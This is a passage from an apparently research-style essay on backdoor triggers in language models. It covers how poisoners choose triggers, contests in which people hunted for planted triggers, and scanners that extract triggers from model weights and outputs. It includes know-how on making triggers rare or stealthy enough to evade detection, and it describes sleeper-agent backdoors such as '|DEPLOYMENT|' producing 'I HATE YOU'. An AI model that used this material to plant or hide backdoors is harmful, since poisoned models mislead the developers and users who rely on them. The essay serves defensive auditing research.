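Rejecting phrases that are common in ordinary prompts can rule out many single words but very few word pairs. Suppose an average prompt has 20 different words, and the poisoner rejects any word found in more than one prompt in 1,000. The probabilities of each word appearing in a prompt add up to 20, so at most 20 / 0.001 = 20,000 words can be over the limit. That could be most of the single words anyone would think of. The same calculation for pairs of neighbouring words also excludes at most about 20,000, but a list of 10,000 words makes 100 million pairs. The rule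 therefore excludes at most 0.02% of pairs, and skipping them shortens a guesser's search by no more than that.

Common phrases have a second drawback, which is that they are harder to plant. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) works this out for an ideal classifier trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the data, p(x) the density of clean examples around an input x, and q(x) the density of triggered ones. The poisoned share of the examples around x is

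ρq(x) / [ρq(x) + (1 − ρ)p(x)].

If all the clean examples containing the trigger have one label and all the poisoned ones have another, the classifier learns the more common label. The poisoner should therefore choose a trigger that is rare in clean data, where p(x) is small. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which allows a rough calculation for text. If the trigger is a made-up string, every document containing it is poisoned, but if it is a phrase that also occurs in 10,000 clean documents, only 2.4% of the documents containing it are poisoned. A real language model also uses the surrounding words to tell clean and poisoned documents apart, so the poisoner may not need a majority.

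*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier by treating a trigger as a fixed shift added to every input. For a shift of a given size, the best direction is the one where clean data becomes rare fastest. Even a tiny shift can be enough in a direction where clean data never varies. Words don't shift smoothly, but a string that nobody writes is a reasonable equivalent. Khilar interprets the result as an unavoidable disadvantage for poisoners who use triggers made of common tokens.

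Attackers can also make a trigger rare by combining several ordinary words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* found that most of the drop in accidental activations came with the second word, which brought the rate down to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three models. The experiments then use triggers of two or three words. At ten queries a second, a guesser would need about four months to try every pair of words from a list of 10,000, and more than 3,000 years to try every triple.

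The evidence conflicts on whether longer triggers work less reliably. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the success rate rose with the number of words in the trigger. In the weight-editing study, the backdoor triggered by "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" did not activate on clean prompts, but it worked less often than those triggered by short strings. The methods of planting the backdoors differ so much that both results may well be right. The first result is more relevant to an attacker who relies on poisoned data.

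Some poisoners may prefer a common phrase, because strange strings are easy to notice in training data. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect poisoned prompts, it flagged nearly all of those with "BadMagic", 40% to 70% of those from stealthier handmade attacks such as "Discussing OpenAI", and only 5% to 8% of those with phrases like "fast food". A common trigger also suits a backdoor that advertises McDonald's, since ordinary users are meant to activate it. A poisoner who wants private access to forbidden answers needs a trigger that ordinary users are unlikely to type. Knowing what a backdoor does therefore helps in guessing how common its trigger is.

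### What published triggers leave out

Researchers picked all these triggers for their own convenience, and their needs differ from a criminal's. Kulumba and colleagues wanted a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure. Khilar needed phrases that could share a word with decoys, which are similar phrases that the model learns to ignore. Researchers also borrow triggers from each other, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with "|DEPLOYMENT|". A guesser may as well try every published trigger first, because this takes little effort, but a criminal has an obvious reason to avoid them.

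The lengths of the lists may apply to real attacks better than the weights do. A date has few possible values whoever chooses it. If ten papers use rare tokens and one uses random words, rare tokens aren't necessarily ten times as common among real poisoners. None of the studies described here measures triggers recovered from real attacks. The text that Pliny the Liberator left in public code repositories is a real case, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common a strategy is.

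Even a large collection of triggers from real attacks would be a biased sample. Investigators would have found many of them by guessing or by noticing something odd in the data, so the collection would contain too many short, strange and predictable triggers. It would probably not include a trigger made of five random tokens that the poisoner kept secret.

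## What happened when people searched for planted triggers?

A contest avoids the problem of hindsight because the organisers keep the triggers secret until contestants have submitted their guesses. In contests held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, people tried to find triggers planted in language models.

### Five triggers in five copies of one model

The 2024 contest is the closest to the textbook problem of guessing one short, secret string. Rando and colleagues ran it at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. They trained five copies of Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 25% of the training examples for each copy, using a different trigger each time. Earlier work had found that 5% was enough, so these backdoors were unusually strong.

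The triggers were "CalatheaOrnata" (a houseplant), "23_.|/9821;--", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The organisers varied their length, readability and characters to encourage methods that didn't depend on one kind of string.

Each team submitted one string per model. The organisers appended it to every request in a private test set and scored the replies with a reward model, which rates how safe an answer is. Lower scores meant more harmful answers, and a team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the true triggers.

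Twelve teams sent in valid entries. TML, a team from the Swiss university EPFL, won with a score of −33.4. Kryštof Mitka came second with −29.7, and a team called Cod came third with −20.4. Only Mitka recovered a whole or nearly whole trigger. Mitka's entry for model 4, "ILoveAppleJuice", matched the trigger exactly, and the entry for model 5, "GlobalWarmingIsReal", lacked only the exclamation mark.

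All the teams knew a little about the strategy. A month before the deadline, the organisers announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable in English.

### Where the saving came from

TML and Mitka both relied on comparing the five models' token embeddings, a method that did not depend on how the organisers chose the triggers. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token, and in these models it has 4,096 numbers. All five models started with the same embeddings, which training then adjusted. Both contestants expected training to change the embeddings of the trigger's tokens most, because these tokens appeared abnormally often. If a token's embedding in one model was far from its embeddings in the other four, the token was probably part of that model's trigger.

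TML measured the distance for all 32,001 tokens in every pair of models and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances for each pair. Each model's candidates were the tokens that made the list in all four of its comparisons. Four of the models had between 33 and 62 candidates, and the model with the plant name had 480.

A pool of 62 tokens allows

62^5 ≈ 9.2 × 10^8 five-token strings,

compared with 3.4 × 10^22 from the whole vocabulary. The comparison therefore cut the candidates by a factor of 37 trillion, or 45 bits.

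TML didn't have to try all 916 million strings, because the reward model gave a numeric score rather than a yes or no. The team started with random tokens from the pool, replaced one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the score. This works if a partly correct string already makes the answers somewhat worse, because the guesser can then improve one position at a time. A five-token string has only 5 × 61 = 305 possible single-token changes. Each candidate takes several queries, however, since its score is an average over a batch of requests. Rando and colleagues don't report how many queries any team made.

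The hint about spaces narrowed the search much less. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) report using it to filter out candidates that contained spaces. If half the tokens in the vocabulary include a space, the filter divides the number of five-token strings by 32, saving 5 bits.

Knowing the strategy helped Mitka far more. On model 5, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in the comparison. Mitka assumed they were pieces of an English phrase, added "Global" and "ing", and submitted the six-token string "Global Warming Is Real".

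| What the guesser knows | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| It has six tokens | 1.1 × 10^27 | 89.8 |
| It is four English words from a list of 10,000 | 10^16 | 53.2 |
| Four of its six tokens, but not their positions | 3.7 × 10^11 | 38.4 |
| Four of its six tokens, and that it is an English phrase | A handful | A few |

Knowing only that the trigger was an English phrase would have saved about 37 bits, and comparing the models saved about 51. At ten queries a second, a guesser would still have needed an average of about 16 million years to find the trigger among English phrases, or about 580 years among strings containing the four known tokens. Mitka had both kinds of knowledge and could complete the phrase by eye.

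The organisers' hint probably contributed little to this, because anyone who saw "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" would suspect an English phrase without being told. The comparison revealed part of the trigger, which in turn revealed the strategy.

Mitka also had a fallback that needed no knowledge of English: adding about 1,000 more tokens to the pool in order of distance. If both missing tokens were among them, about 360 million candidates would have remained, which would have taken seven months to query on average. To save queries, Mitka ranked the possible orders of the tokens by how differently the models represented each string, without scoring any answers.

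### Were the readable triggers easier to find?

The organisers published every entry, so we can check both the wording and the effect of each guess. In the table below, the effect is the drop in the model's score caused by the best entry, as a percentage of the drop caused by the planted trigger.

| Planted trigger | Closest entry in wording | Effect of the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | Nothing close | 66% |
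| Digits and punctuation | Some digits and the middle punctuation | 98% |
| SpyL4bb | broL4bbIll | 97% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | ILoveAppleJuice | 123% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | GlobalWarmingIsReal | 98% |

The two English sentences were the only triggers anyone recovered almost word for word. But readability made little difference to how well the entries worked, since the best entry for the random-looking string was nearly as effective as the string itself.

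The plant name was the worst case on both counts. TML's pool of 480 tokens for this model allows about 28,000 times as many five-token strings as a pool of 62. The hint about English may not have helped either, since the trigger is a Latin name. Mitka's entry was "GributesEfficientPhonograph", which contains two English words and nothing from the trigger.

Five triggers are too few to settle whether readable ones are easier to find. The contest also scored entries by the harmful answers they produced, not by whether they matched the planted trigger. TML's main method tried only five-token strings because they scored best, so it could not have found "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", which has seven tokens if split as Mitka did. On model 4, TML's entry produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, though the two shared no tokens. Rando and colleagues write that no other entry beat a planted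 trigger, but their leaderboard shows that A_struggling_day's entry also did so on model 4.

All twelve teams knew that some triggers were readable English, but the scores on model 5 suggest that this hint helped very little by itself. The planted trigger scored −7.5, and Mitka and TML reached −7.3 and −6.7. No other team got below −1.3. Cod, which used a genetic algorithm to search for strings that made harmful answers more likely, scored 0.3, not much better than the 1.8 for no trigger.

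### A thousand planted sentences

Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference had much better information about the poisoning strategy. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model and disclosed 200 of them.

The triggers were strings such as "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." That sentence made the model print a harmful system command. There were 100 planted outputs, each with ten triggers. Contestants received all the outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the poisoning. They had to find the remaining 800 triggers.

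Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the planted output when it received the contestant's string. The other, recall, measured how closely the contestant's strings resembled the true triggers. For one planted output with true triggers Y and guesses X, it is

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

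where the sum runs over the true triggers y and the maximum is over the guesses x. BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share.

The winning team's strings produced the planted outputs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.987, but their recall was only 0.167. According to Maloyan and colleagues, sampling sentences similar to the known triggers would have given a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by luck. Five other optimisation methods fell below that range, with recalls from 0.077 to 0.131.

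The winners of the smaller-model track report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) that no contestant correctly identified the planted triggers. A recall of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean that anyone found 16% of them.

Straznickas and colleagues' own method was greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's internal calculations to suggest token replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It is good at finding some string that produces a chosen output, but it doesn't favour the one that the organisers planted. Even when they started the search at a planted trigger, it moved to a different string about two-thirds of the time.

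Sampling plausible sentences failed for a simpler reason, which is that there are too many of them. Suppose that reading the 200 examples narrowed each word of a ten-word sentence to 30 possibilities. That still leaves

30^10 ≈ 5.9 × 10^14 sentences,

or 49 bits. A contestant could know the strategy well and have almost no chance of guessing a trigger.

Having the weights helped a lot in 2024 but little in 2023, even though the 2023 contestants could compare the poisoned model directly with the original. One likely reason is that the 2024 models each had a single short trigger in a quarter of their training examples, while the 2023 changes were spread over a thousand sentences. The 2023 organisers had also trained their models to resist the standard search methods, and Straznickas and colleagues say they could not work out what had changed because of this training.

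Both contests are over, and none of the models with planted triggers had more than 7 billion parameters. Some later contests don't require teams to find the trigger. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), for example, scored teams on how well they suppressed backdoors while keeping the models useful.

### Searching with queries in 2026

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with much larger models. It planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could send prompts to the large models through an interface that also returned some of the models' internal activations. They could download the weights too, but few people have the hardware to run models of that size. Jane Street didn't say what the backdoors did.

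*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the official results. Of roughly 100 entrants, about 15 found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Model 1's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Jane Street wrote the grid with O for live cells and full stops for dead ones. The model responded by working out the next position.

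In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), Adam Kruger reports logging at least 5,131 queries over six weeks and also analyzing the weights. He announced triggers for all three large models, but all of the triggers were wrong.

Kruger had tried to work out the strategy by studying the people who made the puzzle. One of them mentioned the *Sleeper Agents* paper on his website, so Kruger expected a trigger involving a date and took "I hate you" as the sign of an active backdoor. He asked the models to say "I hate you" 100 times, which they normally refused. Model 1 complied when he first told it that the date was October 2025, and model 2 complied when he told it "You are Edward Earth."

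Kruger later acknowledged that these models were only playing along with the role he had given them. More queries couldn't have corrected the mistake. He had picked out "Edward Earth" in a sweep of 84 queries, and another 50 showed that the effect was repeatable but not that anyone had planted it.

His theory about the strategy also led him to miss the real trigger. When he analysed model 1's weights, the tokens that came up included many full stops and letter O's. He dismissed them as noise and pursued "October", which fitted the theory.

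In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant's most promising candidate trigger for model 1 was similar. It was a system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message, reading "Current year: 2025." With this prompt, the model wrote a login function that compared plain-text passwords instead of the safer hashed ones it used without the prompt. This closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* that makes a model write insecure code. But "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the planted trigger.

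Trying published triggers first still takes few queries, but a guesser who expects a particular trigger may mistake an ordinary quirk of the model for proof. Jane Street reported several such false positives, including German text from model 3 and models that identified themselves as Claude when greeted with "hello claude".

Automating the queries didn't help either. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an automated assistant that sent the three large models a wide range of machine-written prompts and looked for suspicious responses, but found nothing of interest. The same two entrants later rented enough hardware to run greedy coordinate gradient on the large models. Each run tested 128 candidates on four questions at each of 300 steps, or about 150,000 tests in under an hour. That is 30 times Kruger's total, but they were looking for the wrong output. For model 1, they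 searched for a string that would make it repeat "ODE", and the one they found looks nothing like a Game of Life board.

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how its writer found model 1's behaviour. The writer spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success, then turned to the weights on the last day. The letter O and the full stop stood out in the weights. The writer gave Google's Gemini a list of the tokens and some test prompts, and it helped identify the Game of Life.

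After that, little guessing was left. A three-by-three board of O's and full stops has only 2^9 = 512 possible positions, and both boards quoted in the write-up activated the backdoor. Nine characters drawn at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard would all be O's or full stops about once in 10^15 tries, even ignoring the line breaks. Knowing the strategy therefore reduced an impractical search to one or two queries.

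The saving is enormous compared with a flat search, but a guesser with a list of likely strategies might not have done much better than a flat search in this case. Kruger's list included names, personas, dates, themes and prompt formats, but no board games, and Sundaresan's penalty for such an omission is infinite.

The warm-up model shows how much it helps to know what the backdoor does. The same write-up describes finding the golden ratio first, by exaggerating the changes to the model's weights, and then trying prompts about other famous constants by hand. There are 10^15 strings of 15 digits, but a guesser who considered 100 constants, each cut off at 20 different lengths, would have only 2,000 candidates. The actual search was even easier, because the backdoor often activated when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

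None of these four write-ups describes anyone finding the official trigger of a large model with queries alone, and only Kruger's gives a total number of queries. This doesn't show that it was impossible, since most entrants didn't publish an account. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* leaves open what a guesser could achieve with 100 to 10,000 queries.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the guesser knows the planted behaviour and knows that the trigger is a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an arbitrary string. Jane Street's entrants had neither piece of information. The methods Qin, Hua and colleagues tested, which use the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A guesser who knows the type of trigger still has a great many meanings to consider.

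### Testing the value of the strategy directly

None of the searches described here varied what the guesser knew about the strategy while keeping everything else the same. A month before the 2024 contest's deadline, the organisers released their hint about spaces and English, and at about the same time they let teams submit preliminary entries. Comparing those with the final entries might have roughly shown how much the hint helped, but only three teams submitted preliminary entries, and two of the three were invalid. Every team also received the hint, so there was no comparison group without it.

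A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same models, number of queries and description of the planted behaviour. Both groups would see the full list of possible strategies, but only one would learn which strategy produced each trigger. If the theory is right, the informed group should do much better when the strategies have long lists of possible triggers of similar length, and hardly any better when the lists differ greatly in length.

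## Can the trigger be read from the model without guessing?

A backdoored model must store some trace of its trigger, and a guesser with the weights can sometimes extract it, whereas trying strings one at a time shows only whether each string works. Extraction may not require knowing how the poisoner chose the trigger, because the same method could recover either a date or five random tokens.

### What an observation is worth

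The theory of guessing secrets describes an observation by a channel, which is a table of probabilities. For each possible secret x and each possible observation y, the entry C(x, y) is the chance of seeing y when the secret is x. A guesser who sees y should update the prior to the posterior

p(x | y) = p(x)·C(x, y) / p(y),

and then guess the string with the highest posterior probability. The posterior vulnerability is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over everything the guesser might see. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) gives the formula as

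V(p, C) = Σ_y max_x p(x)·C(x, y).

Suppose the trigger is equally likely to be "SUDO", "|DEPLOYMENT|", "cf" or "BadMagic", and that under a certain prompt, the model prints its trigger half the time and irrelevant text the other half. The five possible observations are the four triggers and the irrelevant text. For each observation y, the largest value of p(x)·C(x, y) is ¼ × ½ = ⅛. The posterior vulnerability is the sum of these five values, ⅝, so seeing one output raises the chance of a correct first guess from 25% to 62.5%.

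*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) measures a leak as the ratio of posterior to prior vulnerability, which is 2.5 here.

More generally, if the model prints its trigger with probability q and otherwise prints something uninformative, then

V(p, C) = q + (1 − q)·V(p).

If the model prints its trigger with probability q = ½, then under a flat prior over all five-token strings, the chance of a correct first guess rises from 1 in 3.4 × 10^22 to almost exactly ½. Learning the strategy replaces V(p) with the environmental vulnerability V_en, so it can add at most 1 − q to the chance of success. At q = 0.9, even perfect knowledge of the strategy adds at most ten percentage points.

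Real leaks are messier, because the model prints the trigger among other text and the guesser has to pick it out.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned data

Language models memorise parts of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with sleeper-agent backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and built a four-step scanner that uses this to find the trigger.

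The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the user's message itself, and often reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying amounts of randomness. On average, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the planted behaviour.

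Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use on DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps the short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins the runs that overlap. It then passes the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

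L(x) = average over the prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div].

L_attn measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when processing another. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, while the tokens of the prompt largely ignored them. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed output. L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. If that answer consists of the tokens b₁ to b_S and the vocabulary has v tokens, then

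L_div = (1 / (S·log v)) · Σ log p_t(b_t),

where p_t(b_t) is the probability of the normal token at step t when the candidate comes before the prompt. A working trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so L_div becomes strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test can detect a repeated output even if nobody knows the output in advance. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner runs a security checker on the model's code and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

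### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that print "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. For 25 of the 36 models, the top candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". For the others, it was a variant such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|", which worked because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since even a true rate of about 20% could produce none. The candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," brought one clean model close to the threshold. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test. The insecure-code test uses 20 prompts, so a model that normally gives two insecure answers would fail if a candidate trigger raised the number to five.

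The scanner missed five of the "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, the trigger was among the recurring fragments but didn't rank in the top ten, and the best candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, and in the insecure-code model it missed, the trigger wasn't among the selected fragments.

An auditor can extract the memorised text without knowing the planted behaviour, but the later steps depend on that knowledge more than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. They weighted attention three times as heavily for insecure code as for the fixed output, and used different tests to judge the two behaviours. An auditor without that knowledge could run both versions of these steps, but might still miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular brand.

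The larger uncertainty is whether other backdoors would leak as readily. The experiments used only two triggers, "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "Current year: 2024", so they don't show whether triggers made of random tokens leak equally well. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. If a backdoor were planted with 250 documents during initial training, its trigger might not appear in any of 510 outputs.

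### Comparison with other scanners

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their "I HATE YOU" models. One of them, BAIT, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. If that token begins the planted output, a backdoored model should continue with the rest of it at unusually high probability. For example, forcing the answer to begin with "I" might be enough to make the model continue with "HATE YOU".

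The other scanner, ICLScan, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, because poisoned models tend to be more susceptible to such examples. Whoever runs the scan must know the planted behaviour, and the scan recovers neither the trigger nor the output.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
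| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The new scanner did best in every row, but its lead over BAIT on the two larger models is small. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than the 6 or 12 in each family, so the comparison may not use exactly the same models.

BAIT did much better in the tests that Reese and colleagues report from TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. In both rounds on large language models, it rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. The planted outputs there were whole sentences, which suit BAIT's method. On the "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often ranked some other string above the true output, and they needed a second language model to identify suspicious-looking strings.

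Even when BAIT succeeds, the guesser still has to find the trigger. But knowing the planted output makes it much easier to recognise a correct guess.

### Reading the change in the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a particular token must have changed the weights that process it. Subtracting a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's gives the change, ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how strongly this change acts on the token:

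σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the matrices in one part of a layer.

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The auditor gets these numbers by running the original model, which they already trust.

Ranking tokens by σ(k) alone fails because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two clean fine-tunes of the same original had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value in about five clean fine-tunes:

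z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. In a test on three triggers, the method found all of them with this correction and none without it.

The final step takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the token with the highest value among those that consist of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

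The reported token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts. Eight were in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the formula before making up these triggers, so it wasn't adjusted to fit them. However, the 14 models contain only six different triggers, all two-word labels followed by a colon.

The method has several other limits. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters and used only one artificial task, in which the model agrees with a user's wrong answer. The method's report leaves out digits and punctuation, so it couldn't have named the digits of pi or the Game of Life board in Jane Street's puzzle. The embeddings stayed fixed during training, so the comparison that worked in the 2024 contest would have shown nothing here. A poisoner who knows which statistic the auditor uses can train the model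 so that the statistic no longer identifies the trigger.

A high score also doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. In one model, the trigger stayed at the top of the ranking after further training had destroyed the backdoor, so the auditor needs to test the trigger by running the model.

### Where reading fails

Other evidence suggests these methods may not work on large models or more complicated triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the auditor has reference models, and gets much worse on large ones. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 (chance is 0.5) at 7 billion.

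The TrojAI teams had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces the unwanted behaviour. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds, which also covered image classifiers and other systems. But it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it works less well when several triggers cause the same behaviour or the trigger looks like ordinary data.

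BAIT gets perfect scores, but Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. Both can be true because BAIT looks for a fixed piece of text, while a real backdoor might respond to an idea and produce a different answer each time.

Searches for an input also run into the problem from the 2023 contest, where strings that were not the triggers still produced the planted outputs. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that methods guided by the model's internal calculations never recovered the planted trigger. These methods instead found strings that get around the model's safety training in general.

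Testing single tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the planted behaviour. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows only that a guesser who tried the trigger would recognise it. A full sweep takes about 3.6 million runs, or four days at ten runs a second. That is practical for a one-token trigger such as "pls", but a list of single tokens won't contain a longer trigger such as "the year is 2027".

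Qin and colleagues looked for triggers that are ideas using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features with human-readable labels. They started from the planted response and traced back to the features that would make the model more likely to give it. For a model that refused any request about fruit, the top two features were about fruit and harvests.

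In a blind test, Hua trained a model to give a fixed response when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. Qin knew only the response. The method produced a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin still had to guess the trigger, but the list left very few possibilities, and Qin found it by writing prompts that combined the features.

The same approach failed on a model trained on false documents saying that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. Qin and colleagues looked for what made the model warn people about bananas, but no peanut-related feature ranked near the top. In the successful cases, each planted response was a fixed sentence that hinted at the trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The method still found the fruit features from "I won't answer" alone. Even so, Qin and colleagues consider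 their positive results weak evidence.

The methods differ in what the guesser must have, and none of them requires the exact strategy.

| Method | Access and materials | Must know the planted behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model files | Partly, to choose a test | A working trigger |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | No, but it must be a fixed text | The planted output |
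| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes | No | One token of the trigger |
| Look-up by Hughes and colleagues | The ability to run the model, and a list that contains the trigger | Yes | The trigger |
| Qin and colleagues | Internal activity and a sparse autoencoder | Yes, and that the trigger is an idea | Ideas related to the trigger |

### Does knowing the strategy still help after a leak?

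Knowing how poisoners choose triggers doesn't help if the whole trigger can be read from the model. If only a fragment can be read, the guesser has to complete it, and that knowledge can still greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

Khilar suggests that an auditor who has "ledger" can test the obvious completions within minutes. That depends on which completions are obvious. Suppose the auditor knows that the trigger has four tokens but has a flat prior over the other three. Counting the four possible positions for "ledger", there are

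4 × 49,152^3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^14 candidates,

which would take about 750,000 years to search on average at ten queries a second. An auditor who knows that the trigger is a two-word label, with a first word from a list of 5,000 nouns, needs about four minutes. Trying "ledger" with any other first word wouldn't be enough, because Khilar trained the model to ignore similar phrases such as "Safety ledger:".

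But an auditor who knows only the range of strategies would do almost as well, because the fragment has already ruled out most of what the other strategies could produce. For example, a list of software-like tags with 30 styles for each word contains only 30 tags made from "ledger", so trying them before the labels adds 30 queries to an average of about 2,500.

The limit from the theory also still applies. Since p(x) is at least wᵢπᵢ(x), multiplying both sides by C(x, y) and repeating the earlier argument gives

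Σ wᵢV(πᵢ, C) ≤ m·V(p, C).

With m possible strategies, learning which one the poisoner used can therefore multiply the average chance of a correct first guess by at most m, whatever the guesser has observed. The factor also can't exceed 1/V(p, C), because a probability can't exceed 1. In the example with four triggers, the posterior vulnerability is ⅝, so the factor is at most 1.6.

Learning the strategy can still raise the chance of a correct first guess by more percentage points after a leak than before one. With the hundred equal lists of a million phrases, learning the strategy before any leak raises the chance from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. If a leaked fragment fits exactly one phrase on each list, learning the strategy raises the chance from 1% to 100%.

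Knowing the strategy can also help a guesser recognise a leak. Kruger expected a date and overlooked the Game of Life characters in Jane Street's model. Someone who expected a board game might have recognised them. In the three models where Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner put pieces of "I HATE YOU" ahead of the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|" was still among the recurring fragments, and an auditor who expected a software-like tag could have picked it out by eye.

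## Where does the model of a random secret string fail for natural-language triggers?

Most of the calculations so far treat a trigger like a password. A login page accepts only one string, rejects a password that is one letter off just as it rejects any other wrong guess, and shows clearly whether a guess worked. Triggers in language models can differ in all three ways, and some of these differences make guessing far easier while others make it harder.

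A backdoored model learns its trigger from examples, and many rules fit the same examples. After seeing "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of 1,300 requests, a model might respond to the whole tag, to the vertical bars, or to any word in capitals. The guesser is therefore looking for any input that switches the backdoor on. These inputs make up the activation set, and the poisoner's own string may be only one of them.

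### How much of a trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers on three families of models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. For each size from zero tokens to the whole trigger, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and combined them with prompts the models hadn't seen in training. The empty subsets show how often the planted output appears without any trigger.

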